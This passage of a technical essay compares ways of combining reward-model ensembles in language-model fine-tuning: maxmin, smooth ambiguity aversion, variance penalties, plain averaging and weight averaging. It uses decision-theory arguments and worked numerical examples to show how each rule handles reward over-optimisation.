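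The proof derives, rather than assumes, that at least one ensemble member is unlikely to overestimate. Each member estimates how often one response beats another, and a small adjustment lowers that estimate. Because the members learn from separate data, their sampling errors are independent, and the probability that all K estimates are too high is at most exp(−2K/7). This bound is 24 per cent for five members and 6 per cent for ten. For the guarantee to hold for every prompt and every pair of responses at once, K has to grow with the logarithm of the number of such combinations. With one prompt, 20 responses and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires 32 members. Yet three members did best in a simulation with 20 responses, and the language-model experiments used two to four, so either the formula requires more members than necessary or the theory does not cover the ensembles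 that worked.

The coverage condition is again about a single policy. For a comparison policy π* and a dataset whose responses come from π_data, it uses

C* = Σ π*(y)² / π_data(y), averaged over prompts

If π* always gives a response that makes up a tenth of the data for its prompt, C* is 10. If it makes up a thousandth, C* is 1,000, and the same guarantee takes 100 times as many comparisons. Without pessimism, the guarantee depends instead on the largest C* of any policy, which is determined by the rarest response in the data, even if that response is bad.

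The theorem treats prompts and responses as entries in a finite table, with no generalisation between them. Its bound grows with the number of possible responses, so for language it is too large to be useful. Keeping the members independent also requires splitting the data, so each member sees only 1/K of it. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest ensemble that ensures pessimism. The proof does not apply to ensembles like that of Coste and colleagues, who gave every member all the data because members trained on less performed worse.

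### The veto and the size of the ensemble

Maxmin judges each response by its lowest score, however many members disagree with that score. If the score is a mistake, one member's error is enough to reject a good response, as happened to response D in the three-response example. Coste and colleagues concede that this much caution can hurt performance.

Adding members makes vetoes more common. Suppose each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of badly underrating a given good response. The chance that at least one does so is 23 per cent with five members and 72 per cent with 25. Defenders can answer that a veto does little harm when other good responses are available, which is often true in best-of-n with a large n. It is less true when one member systematically underrates, say, refusals or very short answers, because it then vetoes all the good responses of that kind.

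Maxmin also becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores for a response are independent draws from a normal distribution, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the expected minimum depends only on the ensemble size, K. A table from the University of Washington gives the values for 5 and 10 members, and the integral in John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the value for 25. The table below lists these values with the chance of a veto under the 5 per cent assumption, and gives the same figures for a rule that uses the second-lowest score.

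| Members | Lowest score: distance below mean | Lowest score: chance of veto | Second-lowest: distance below mean | Second-lowest: chance of veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 23% | 0.50 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 40% | 1.00 | 9% |
| 25 | 1.97 | 72% | 1.52 | 36% |

Maxmin therefore behaves roughly like the mean minus a coefficient times the standard deviation. Going from 5 members to 25 raises the coefficient by about 70 per cent, so a developer who chooses K also sets the level of caution, even if unintentionally. A correlation of 0.75 between the scores halves the minimum's distance below the mean, so it takes about 60 such members to be as cautious as five independent ones.

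The same issue arises in reinforcement learning with value estimates, which predict an agent's future reward. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) derives the bias that results from taking the lowest of several estimates for each action and then the highest of those minimums, and its formula also applies to best-of-n. Suppose eight responses are equally good and every score has an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. With one reward model, the winning score is too high by 0.78 on average. The excess falls to 0.40 with two models and 0.13 with three, but the score is too low by 0.06 with four and by 0.44 with eight. With 1,000 responses, removing the excess takes about 11 models. The right number of models therefore depends on how hard the developer optimises, and *Maxmin Q-learning* treats the number of estimates as a setting to tune.

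An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained simulated robots from fixed datasets, using the minimum value estimate from an ensemble of networks. The number of networks needed varied widely. Five or fewer were enough on some datasets, but the tasks with a one-legged hopping robot needed 200 to 500, partly because the networks responded to changes in the robot's actions in similar ways and so disagreed too little about unfamiliar actions. Adding a training term that made them respond differently reduced the number needed to under 50.

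### Softer versions of maxmin

The simplest remedy for the veto is to use the second-lowest score. One faulty low score then has no effect, and with five members the chance of a veto in the table falls from 23 to 2 per cent. But the guarantee now holds only if at least two members do not overrate the response. In the three-response example, only the fifth member penalises the flaw in response B, so ranking by the second-lowest score puts B first, just as averaging does. Duplicates can now change the result too, since a copy of the lowest-scoring member restores the veto.

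In a larger ensemble, a developer can use a low quantile instead of the minimum, such as the score that a tenth of the members fall below. For independent normal scores, this quantile approaches 1.28 standard deviations below the mean as the ensemble size K grows, whereas the minimum keeps falling. The level of caution then no longer depends on K, but the developer has to choose the quantile. With only five members, there is little room for a low quantile between the minimum and the second-lowest score.

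Barla and colleagues replaced the minimum in PEPO with a softer rule. Sampling exactly from PEPO's policy involves drawing responses from one member and rejecting many of them, and as training went on, the sampler rejected nearly all of them under the minimum. The softer rule uses the members' mean probability minus η times the standard deviation. Their guarantee still holds if η = √(K − 1), where the formula never exceeds the minimum. In practice η = 0.1 worked better, but the guarantee does not cover that value.

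Another variant, alpha-maxmin, mixes the worst case with the best:

V(y) = a · min R_i(y) + (1 − a) · max R_i(y)

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a criterion of this kind in 1951. The weight a, which economists usually write as alpha, measures pessimism on a scale from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the ambiguity aversion coefficient α. Gilboa and Marinacci report that the rule is surprisingly hard to derive from conditions on choice, because the same choices can fit different combinations of a and the set of models. This difficulty matters little to a developer, who already knows which models are in the ensemble.

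Using the maximum is a bigger problem. It gives weight to the member that overrates a response most, which is the error that optimisation exploits. The one-honest-member guarantee also fails for any a below 1. Alpha-maxmin does not separate the good disputed response, D, from the bad one, B, in the three-response example either. B is worth 3 − 4a, D is worth 2 − 2a, and the safe response A is worth 1. Both B and D fall below A when a exceeds one half, so no value of a ranks D above A and B below it.

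## The case for smooth ambiguity aversion

Alpha-maxmin uses only the highest and lowest scores and ignores how many members agree with either. The smooth rule uses every score and raises its penalty gradually as the scores spread out. This is how it could accept D, the good disputed response, and reject B, the bad one, in the earlier example. Its defenders also value it for separating how much to trust each reward model from how cautious to be.

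### How much one member can change

Differentiating the certainty equivalent c with respect to one member's score gives

∂c/∂R_i = μ_i exp(−αR_i) / Σ_j μ_j exp(−αR_j)

This is the weight q_i that the imagined adversary puts on member i. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so raising any one score raises c, but by less than the score rose. Under maxmin, the lowest-scoring member has all the weight, and the weight jumps to another member when that member becomes the lowest.

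Suppose four equally weighted members give a response a 3 while the fifth member's score varies. With α = 0.5 the values are:

| Fifth member's score | Averaging | Smooth | Maxmin | Fifth member's weight, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.41 | 1 | 40% |
| −1 | 2.2 | 1.35 | −1 | 65% |
| −5 | 1.4 | −1.92 | −5 | 93% |

If the fifth member scores the response two points lower than the others, the response loses about 0.6 points under the smooth rule and 2 under maxmin. If the gap is eight points, it loses almost 5 under the smooth rule. Ordinary errors therefore have little effect under the smooth rule, but a malfunctioning member that returns a hugely negative score can still veto a response. Setting a minimum for each member's scores would limit this effect.

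Errors in the other direction matter more, because optimisation seeks them out. Suppose members with a combined weight of m do not overrate a response, so that R_i ≤ r* for each of them. Their terms alone make Σ μ_i exp(−αR_i) at least m · exp(−αr*), and therefore

c ≤ r* + (1/α) log(1/m)

The bound holds however high the other members' scores are. With five equal members and α = 1, one member that overrates the response can push c at most 0.22 above the true reward. The limit is 0.51 for two such members and 1.61 for four. Under averaging, even one can raise the score without limit. Maxmin's guarantee is stricter, since the excess stays at zero as long as one member does not overrate the response, but it is the same however many such members there are.

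The smooth rule is also less sensitive than maxmin to the size of the ensemble. If scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then with α = 1 the expected certainty equivalent is 0.36 below the mean for five members, 0.42 for ten and 0.47 for 25. It is never more than 0.5 below the mean, whereas the expected minimum keeps falling as the ensemble grows.

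Having a gradient everywhere helps mainly when a developer applies the rule to whole policies. The members' weights then shift gradually as the policy changes, whereas under maxmin, training can swing between members as the one giving the policy its lowest value changes. The advantage is smaller for scores of single responses, because algorithms such as PPO don't differentiate the score. Epstein (2010) notes in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* that economists have applied maxmin fruitfully in finance despite its kinks.

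### Separating belief from attitude

Klibanoff and colleagues use the example of an employer and a worker who have the same information about future output to show why it is useful to separate attitude to ambiguity from information. An economist may want to know how the best contract changes if the worker becomes more averse to ambiguity. In the smooth model, the economist can work this out by changing φ alone, whereas in the maxmin model the set of distributions reflects both attitude and information.

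A developer with an ensemble faces the same difficulty. In the earlier example, three members gave a response a 4 and the fourth gave it −2. Suppose fresh human comparisons show that the fourth member is unreliable, and the developer cuts its weight from 25 to 5 per cent. With α = 0.5, the certainty equivalent rises from 0.49 to 2.66. The minimum stays at −2 until the developer removes the fourth member, and then it jumps to 4. If the developer later trains a model to give medical advice, they can raise α without changing the weights. With maxmin, they can make either kind of change only by choosing which members to include.

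### Where the variance penalty goes wrong

The variance penalty also uses every score and is simpler. It keeps only the first two terms in the expansion of c, with λ = α/2. Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments, although many other reasonable values also did well.

With that λ, a response that scores 1 from all five members earns a reward of 1. If one member's score rises to 5, the mean rises to 1.8 but the variance rises to 2.56, so the reward falls to 1.8 − 1.28 = 0.52, which is lower than any member's score. The exponential form with the matching α of 1 gives 1.22 for the same scores.

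The derivative of the variance penalty shows when this happens:

∂/∂R_i (mean − λ · variance) = (1/K) · (1 − 2λ(R_i − mean))

The derivative is negative once a score exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), which is one point when λ = 0.5. In the example, the response's value rises until the fifth score reaches 2.25 and then falls. Once the fifth score passes 3.5, the response ranks below the one whose scores are all 1.

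The penalty behaves this way because it is exact only for a normal distribution, which is symmetric. A normal curve with a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 2.56 has nearly a third of its area below 1, where no member's score lies. Hahami and colleagues plot a similar case in which eight of ten members rate a suspect response highly and two flag it. As the penalty grows, the variance form drops below the lowest score, a value they note no distribution over the members' scores can justify.

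Because variance is symmetric, the variance penalty also treats a lone low score, which is a warning, the same as a lone high score, which is an endorsement. The scores 2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6 and −1.4 have the same mean and variance as 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, so both responses score 0.52 after the penalty. The exponential form with α = 1 gives 0.14 to the response with the lone low score and 1.22 to the one with the lone high score.

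The variance penalty has some merit here, because a lone high score may mean that the policy has found a flaw in one member, and disagreement in either direction may mean that a response is unlike the training data. But the exponential form already prevents any one of the five members from adding more than 0.22 points in this example. This removes most of the reward for exploiting that member, without ranking the response below one that it matches or beats on every score.

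### Choosing alpha

After fixing the scale of the scores, a developer can choose α by deciding the lowest undisputed score they would accept in place of a disputed one. Suppose two equally credible members score a response at 2 and 0. If the lowest undisputed score the developer would accept instead is 0.8, α is about 0.4, and if it is 0.57, α is 1. The developer can also optimise with several values of α and have people judge the results, which takes more human labour but tests the choice directly.

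Hahami and colleagues propose a default that needs no tuning: α = 1/β (λ = 1/(2β) in the variance form). It makes sense to be more cautious when β is small, because the policy can then move further from its starting point, and the reward models' errors do more harm the further it moves.

The amount of ambiguity aversion is harder to defend. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in the PPO runs where pessimistic ensembles prevented over-optimisation. With that coefficient, the default would set λ to 50, and a standard deviation of 0.2 between members would lower a response's score by two points. In the exponential form α would be 100, which with five members puts c within 0.02 of the minimum. Best-of-n has no β, so the default can't be applied there.

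Hahami and colleagues also allow the adversary's penalty to be a multiple of β, which means there is again a parameter to choose. They suspect that a freely tuned λ partly corrects for variance estimates that don't match the real uncertainty. A fixed λ can't make that correction, so it needs well-calibrated reward models. Ordinary preference training hinders calibration because it gives the same label to a response that 51 per cent of people prefer and one that 99 per cent prefer.

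### Estimating disagreement from a few members

If the five members of an ensemble are a sample from a much wider range of plausible reward models, their disagreement is only an estimate of the disagreement across that range. For normally distributed scores, a variance estimated from K members has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71 per cent for five members and 47 per cent for ten. Reducing it to 20 per cent takes 51 members.

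Optimisation makes these errors worse. The estimated variance is less than a quarter of the true variance about 9 per cent of the time with five members, and just over 1 per cent of the time with ten. With five members, about 90 of 1,000 equally disputed responses would seem much less disputed than they are, and best-of-n would tend to pick from those 90. Both the variance penalty and the exponential form have this weakness.

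The exponential form is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble, because it depends on the whole lower tail of the distribution. Suppose 90 per cent of plausible reward models score a response 3 and the rest score it −5. With α = 1, the correct certainty equivalent is −2.7. An ensemble of five has a 59 per cent chance of containing no low-scoring model, in which case the estimate is 3. If it contains exactly one, the estimate is −3.4. Hahami and colleagues show that the estimate is too high on average, and that this bias grows with the spread of the scores and with α.

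This is why they recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles even though they derived the exponential form. Five scores give some information about the mean and variance but very little about the tail, so leaving the tail out may be better than estimating it badly. If the true distribution is normal, leaving it out introduces no error. They take the variance penalty's success in experiments as a sign that real ensembles are reasonably symmetric. They also point to reward models with a Bayesian last layer, for which the variance form is exact because a single network produces a normal distribution over the reward.

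Their other reason, that the exponential form is sensitive to low outliers, is weaker than it first seems. The logarithm offsets most of the growth in exp(−αR_i) when one score is very low, and c never falls by more than the score does, whereas the variance grows with the square of the deviation. For the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −5, the variance penalty as Hahami and colleagues estimate it gives −5.0, and the exponential form gives −3.4. The exponential form is slightly harsher with milder outliers. It gives response B 0.54, compared with 0.60 under the variance penalty.

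The recommendation therefore depends on treating the members as a sample. If the developer treats them as the full list of candidates, as in the smooth model, there is no unseen tail to estimate, and nothing offsets the variance penalty's flaws. When α times the spread of the scores is small, the two forms give nearly the same value, so the choice between them hardly matters.

### Epstein's paradox

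The theoretical case for the smooth rule depends on whether μ represents belief and φ represents attitude. Choices between ordinary bets do not always settle what μ and φ are. If φ is a straight line, for example, any two priors with the same average distribution lead to the same choices. Klibanoff and colleagues dealt with this in 2005 by assuming that people can also bet on which distribution is right, and that they rank those bets by ordinary expected utility. For a reward model, such a bet might pay out if the third member turned out to be correct. Epstein challenges this assumption in his first thought experiment.

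An urn holds three balls. One has the label r, and each of the other two has the label b or g, in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball and fills a second urn according to its label:

- r: one red, one blue and one green ball
- b: one red and two blue balls
- g: one red and two green balls

When betting on the second urn, people who dislike ambiguity will prefer red to blue, and "blue or green" to "red or green", because the preferred bet in each pair has a known chance of winning. The same pattern seems natural for bets on the labels. As Epstein applies the smooth model, it allows the pattern for colours but rules it out for labels, because a label determines which distribution is right. Epstein finds this backwards, since people know less about the labels than about the colours.

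A variation challenges the separation of μ and φ. The first urn now holds 90 balls, of which 30 are labelled r, and people then learn that at least 20 are labelled b and at least 20 are labelled g. This reduces the ambiguity, so a bet on blue from the second urn should become more attractive. But by symmetry each label has a probability of one third both before and after the news, so μ does not change, and only a change in φ can explain the new preference. Epstein concludes that nobody can measure φ in one setting and apply it in another. If that is right, a developer who chooses α by considering one ensemble has no reason to reuse it for the next.

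Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's description of the states is too coarse. The news is about the labels in the first urn, so a state has to specify the label as well as the colour. The candidate models are then that urn's possible compositions. In their version the urn holds six balls, two of them labelled r, so there are five possible compositions. Learning that there is at least one b and one g eliminates two. This changes μ but not φ, and makes the bet on blue more attractive, as it should. The ambiguity-averse pattern also appears for bets on labels.

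The reply works, and it has a consequence for ensembles. Suppose two members score a response at 2 and 0, and α = 1:

- If a long track record shows that each member is right half the time, the uncertainty is ordinary risk. The only candidate is an even mixture of the two, and the response is worth 1, as under averaging.
- If the first member is right either 25 or 75 per cent of the time, and the developer finds both rates equally plausible, the candidates value the response at 0.5 and 1.5. Its certainty equivalent is 0.88.
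- If one member is always right and the developer has no evidence about which, each member is a candidate, and the certainty equivalent is 0.57.

All three cases give each member an average weight of one half, so the ambiguity penalty should cover only the doubt that remains about the weights. Applying the full penalty to weights that rest on solid evidence is too cautious. The formula fits much better when a developer adopts equal weights out of ignorance.

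Epstein's second thought experiment involves two urns of red and blue balls whose unknown compositions are independent. A player can bet on red from the first urn, bet on red from the second, or toss a coin to decide between the two bets. Epstein sees no reason to value the coin toss, since neither bet hedges the other. Under maxmin, the coin toss also has no added value, because both urns might be unfavourable. Klibanoff and colleagues compare the coin toss to spreading money over independent investments. They cite a laboratory experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji in which ambiguity aversion was associated with a preference for this kind of mixture.

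The difference matters for training a policy. Suppose one style of response is worth 2 or 0 depending on whether long answers deserve their high scores, and another is worth 2 or 0 depending on an unrelated question about citations. With α = 1 and even odds on both questions, each style alone has a certainty equivalent of 0.57, while a policy that uses each style half the time has a certainty equivalent of 0.76. Maxmin assigns 0 to all three, so it provides no reason to diversify. As with the earlier mixture of y₁ and y₂, the developer gets this benefit only by applying the smooth rule to the whole policy.

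### Whether mu can be a belief about reward models

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the smooth model a foundation that uses only choices between ordinary acts, without bets on models. They require the candidate distributions to be identifiable, meaning that some observable fact would reveal which one is true. Under their conditions, a person's choices determine both μ and φ, apart from an arbitrary scale and zero point. If φ is a straight line, however, choices reveal only the average distribution.

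They also show that the same preferences can be described as those of a person who has a single probability estimate but lacks the information that would make them confident in it. In an example they borrow from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, someone hesitates to put one number on a team's chance of winning but would readily do so after learning whether the star player is fit. A developer might similarly hesitate to put a value on a medical answer until someone checks whether the study it cites exists.

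If one member of the ensemble matched the true reward, enough new human comparisons would let developers identify it, because members that assign different reward gaps to two responses predict different rates of preference. The weight μ_i would then be the probability that member i is correct, and developers could update it with each new comparison. If every member is partly wrong, μ_i is at best a rough measure of relative trust.

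The theorem also does not apply directly to an ensemble, because Denti and Pomatto assume that each individual model has zero probability under μ. In an equally weighted ensemble of five, each member has a probability of 20 per cent. Their result fits a continuous family of reward functions better, such as the region of plausible weights in the linear setting of Zhu and colleagues.

Denti and Pomatto accept that the smooth model is demanding, because its user has to know what information would resolve the ambiguity. A policymaker facing a complex and unfamiliar issue such as climate change may not know this, and Denti and Pomatto suggest that maxmin may be less demanding in such cases. Developers are in much the same position when they train a model on questions whose answers no annotator can check.

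## The case for plain averaging

Maxmin and the smooth rule both penalise a response when the models disagree about it. Bayesians object that an average over the models already accounts for their disagreement, so any further penalty lowers expected reward.

Suppose μ is a sound posterior, meaning that μ_i is the probability, given all the evidence, that member i's scores are the true rewards. The developer wants the highest expected true reward after the KL penalty. The penalty is the same whichever member is right, so

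Σ μ_i · (J_i − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)) = E_π[ Σ μ_i R_i(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The right-hand side is ordinary training on the average score. A rule that leads to a different policy can at best match it on the quantity the developer set out to maximise. The two averages can be taken in either order, so averaging also avoids the conflict between judging single responses and judging whole policies.

In the earlier three-response example, response D scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. If each member is equally likely to be right, D has an expected reward of 1.6, against 1 for the safe response A. Maxmin picks A and gives up 0.6 points on average. A developer might still want to hedge if the same member is right about every prompt, because choosing responses like D is then one large bet, with an 80 per cent chance of scoring a point more than A on every prompt and a 20 per cent chance of scoring a point less. A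 Bayesian would reply that the reward scale should already reflect how bad that loss would be. Bradley-Terry scores don't do this, since they measure how reliably judges prefer one response to another. A developer who especially fears some kinds of answer would have to rescale the scores before averaging them.

### The optimiser's curse

The response with the highest average score usually turns out worse than its score, which seems to count against averaging. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens in any choice based on noisy estimates, even unbiased ones, because picking the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the excess is about 2, according to Muehlhauser (2011), in *The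 Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Real differences between the options reduce the effect, but slowly. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler consider three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, yet the estimate for the chosen option is still too high by 0.54. The original paper had given this figure as 0.22.

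Their remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with a prior over the true values and rank the options by their posterior means. Suppose best-of-n draws 100 responses whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model adds an independent standard normal error to each. The scores have a variance of 2, and the highest of 100 normal draws lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average. The winner's raw score therefore averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55, but its true quality averages only 1.77. The posterior mean predicts this:

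posterior mean = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the posterior mean is half the score. This prediction still holds for the selected winner because the selection depends only on the scores, and the posterior mean is already conditional on them.

Halving every score corrects the developer's expectations but leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged. Averaging five reward models with independent errors does improve the choice. It cuts the error variance to 0.2 and raises the winner's true quality from 1.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.51 for perfect scores. Ranking by the lowest of the five scores gives only about 2.15, because the minimum of five errors varies more than their mean.

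If some scores are noisier than others, the posterior mean does change the ranking. An error with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves 80 per cent of the score, and one with a standard deviation of 2 leaves 20 per cent. A noisy score of 5 therefore shrinks to 1, below an accurate score of 2, which shrinks to 1.6. This resembles pessimism, but a pessimistic penalty always lowers a score, while shrinkage pulls scores towards the prior mean from both sides, so a noisy score of −5 rises to −1.

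Subtracting a variance penalty from the posterior mean can favour the wrong response. A response with a noisy score of 6 has a posterior mean of 1.2 and a posterior variance of 0.8, while one with an accurate score of 1.25 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.2. With λ = 0.5, their penalised values are 0.8 and 0.9, so the second response ranks higher despite its lower expected quality.

### How quickly the average improves

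Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a result of this kind for training. Their Theorem 3 applies to K reward models drawn independently from one distribution, such as separate training runs. It assumes that the models are unbiased, meaning that for any response, the average score over all possible runs equals the true reward. As K grows, the policy trained on the mean score approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward. The bound on the gap shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many models.

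The proof first shows that similar reward functions produce policies of similar quality. If one policy trains on r and another on s, their true rewards differ by at most

C · (standard deviation of r*) · (root-mean-square difference between r and s)

where the last two factors are taken over the reference policy's responses. The mean of K independent scores differs from its long-run average by an amount that shrinks as 1/√K, and the theorem follows.

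The theorem's weakness is its constant C, which can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. For scores between −1 and 1, this bound is 7.4 at β = 1 but nearly 5 billion at β = 0.1, so with a weak KL penalty the theorem guarantees almost nothing for an ensemble of practical size. Real ensembles may do far better than the worst case, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues do not test any. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to the optimum for the biased average rather than the true optimum.

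### A Bayesian argument for optimism

Bayesian reasoning can also lead to a rule that rewards disagreement, the optimistic score β log E[exp(r/β)] that Hahami and colleagues obtain by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal. To make this a valid probability, they shift the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior over responses, then gives

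π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · E[exp(r/β)]

and matching this to the KL-penalised optimum yields the optimistic score.

When the uncertainty is normally distributed, the bonus for disagreement is variance/(2β), the same size as the pessimistic penalty but with the opposite sign. Two equally credible scores of 2 and 0 combine to 1.43 at β = 1 and to 1.93 at β = 0.1, close to the maximum of 2.

Plain averaging takes the expected value of reward, which is the developer's objective, while the optimistic rule averages the probability of an event introduced for mathematical convenience. The exponential form of that probability makes the rule risk-seeking, and a developer who cares about expected reward has no reason to be. Hahami and colleagues themselves recommend the pessimistic version against over-optimisation. Under their default, where β also sets the size of the bonus or penalty, the choice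 between the two versions hardly matters when the KL penalty is strong. For example, with a variance of 1 and β = 10, the bonus and the penalty are each only 0.05.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of K members has to run K networks on every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the networks' weights into a single reward model. They fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and the starting checkpoint, and then take the mean of each weight. This works because the copies stay close enough together that the weights between them also give a working model, but it would fail for networks trained separately from scratch. Over the small distances between copies, a network's output is roughly linear in its weights, so the score from the mean weights is close to the mean score.

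On a summarisation task, a policy trained on an average of several reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model, with a larger language model as the judge. Averaging more models delayed over-optimisation, as measured by a separate control model. Going from six models to ten delayed it further but did not raise the peak control score.

Weight averaging also handled wrong labels better. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25 per cent of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong ones than an average of scores did and ranked unfamiliar summaries more accurately. They explain this with a simplified two-layer network. If a fraction p of the training runs learns a feature, averaging the scores gives that feature an influence proportional to p. Averaging the weights makes its influence proportional to p², because p enters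 once through the layer that detects the feature and again through the layer that uses it. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20 per cent of its influence under score averaging and 4 per cent under weight averaging. A feature that every run learns keeps all of its influence under both methods, whether or not it is a good guide to quality.

In the optimisation experiments, Ramé and colleagues compared their method only with score-averaging ensembles of two models, because larger ones needed too much computation. *Merge and Guide* (2025) supports the approximation, finding that merging the weights of value models, which score partial text to guide generation, closely matched combining their separate predictions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models among the training signals it used, alongside code execution and known answers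 to maths problems. A merged model returns only one score, though, so a developer can't see where the original models disagreed or apply maxmin or the smooth rule to it.

### When new information overturns a plan

Another argument for averaging concerns choices made in stages. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A player wins if the ball drawn is yellow. If it is not, the player is told so and then bets on red or black.

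Before hearing anything about the ball, a maxmin player plans to bet on red, because "red or yellow" wins with a known probability of two thirds. But once the player hears that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red could be anything from zero to two thirds, while the chance of black is at least one third. The player therefore switches to black and ends up with "black or yellow", the combination they had rejected. A player who foresees the switch would pay not to hear whether the ball is yellow. One who doesn't might pay a small fee to take the bet in this form, even if "black or yellow" was available without the fee.

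Sticking to the plan by force of will also has a drawback, because it makes later choices depend on money already spent. Suppose each bet pays 10, and a maxmin player can pay 3 in advance to win on yellow as well. A player who pays should later bet on red, and one who declines should bet on black, even though the odds and the prizes still at stake are the same.

The same reversal can happen with reward models. In the earlier example, one member scored y₁ high and y₂ low, the other did the reverse, and both scored y₃ at 0.9. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are the disputed responses to two equally common kinds of prompt, and y₃ is a safe response to either. Before a prompt arrives, a policy of always giving the disputed response is worth 1 under either member, so it beats the safe policy. Once the prompt is known, maxmin and the smooth rule with α = 1 both switch to the safe response. The developer gives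 up a plan worth 1 for a response worth 0.9, even though the prompt revealed nothing about which member is right. Averaging values the disputed response at 1 both before and after the prompt is known.

*Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) reviews several replies from economists. Epstein and Schneider showed that, for a fixed sequence of information, maxmin gives consistent plans if the set of candidates includes every combination of what might be true at each stage. In the prompt example, this means letting a different member be right about each kind of prompt, as response-level maxmin already does. The developer then plans from the start to give the safe response and never reverses, so consistency comes from being more cautious at the outset.

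Hanany and Klibanoff instead revise beliefs so that the original plan remains best. The player who paid 3 to win on yellow would therefore discard every composition of the urn with fewer than 20 red balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change in response to facts, not to keep a plan intact. Savochkin and colleagues prove that full consistency in the smooth model requires the exponential form of φ and a further condition on beliefs, except in two special cases. This also favours the exponential form, though the prompt example shows that the form alone is not enough.

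In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories of ambiguity aversion do not justify Ellsberg's choices as rational, but argues that a rational person may still want robust decisions. In his view, such decisions depend on the context, so they can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

The objection has limited practical importance for reward models. A developer who trains a policy once and deploys it has carried out the plan. The reversal matters mainly when a developer trains with policy-level pessimism and then chooses again for each prompt, for example with pessimistic best-of-n.

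Beliefs can also be consistent without being well founded. Gilboa and Marinacci entered the details of a 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators and got estimates of his ten-year risk of heart disease ranging from 25 to 53 per cent. The Bayesian axioms require him to settle on a probability but don't determine which one he should choose. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

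### Why an ensemble mean is not a posterior mean

The case for averaging depends on μ being a sound posterior, and putting equal weights on five networks does not make it one. A sound posterior mean stays close to the prior mean where there is little evidence. In the shrinkage formula, the weight on the score falls towards zero as the error variance grows. A response unlike anything in the training data should therefore get roughly the value the developer would have given it before seeing any scores. A cautious developer would set that value low for strange text that no annotator has judged.

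Nothing pulls an ensemble mean back in this way. The training loss corrects members when they misrank responses in the data, but their scores on other responses depend on how the networks happen to extrapolate. Ramé and colleagues note that reward models can become poorly calibrated on unfamiliar responses and give more extreme scores. If all five members give extreme scores in the same direction, their average is extreme too.

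Plain averaging can pick the response with lower expected quality even when the members' errors are independent. Suppose true quality again has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the errors of five members have a standard deviation of 1 on familiar responses and 4 on unfamiliar ones. A familiar response with an average score of 2.5 has an expected quality of 2.08, while an unfamiliar response with an average score of 4 has an expected quality of 0.95. Plain averaging picks the unfamiliar one and loses 1.13 points on average.

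Pessimistic rules usually avoid this mistake, because the ensemble members disagree more about the unfamiliar response. The lowest score any member gives it is −0.65 on average, compared with 1.34 for the familiar response. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 typically scores the unfamiliar response at about −4 and the familiar one at about 2. None of these figures is a good estimate of quality, but they rank the two responses correctly. A penalty for disagreement can therefore help even a developer who is not averse to ambiguity, because it is a crude substitute for the shrinkage that the ensemble mean lacks.

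If the error variances are known, Bayesian shrinkage of each score is a better method than plain averaging. In practice, the developer has to infer those variances from disagreement among the ensemble's members, which works only to the extent that the ensemble approximates a posterior.

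## Whether a prior over reward models is available

Averaging and the smooth rule, unlike maxmin, need the weights μ. A developer can always assign weights, and usually makes them equal. Whether those weights express a belief worth acting on depends on how the ensemble members came to differ and whether their scores are comparable.

### A common zero for every prompt

The zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. The loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so training can add one constant to an ensemble member's scores for a cooking question and another to its scores for a tax question. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the shifted score as r(x, y) + C(x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. They point out that minimums and medians across members are meaningless if each member has its own C(x).

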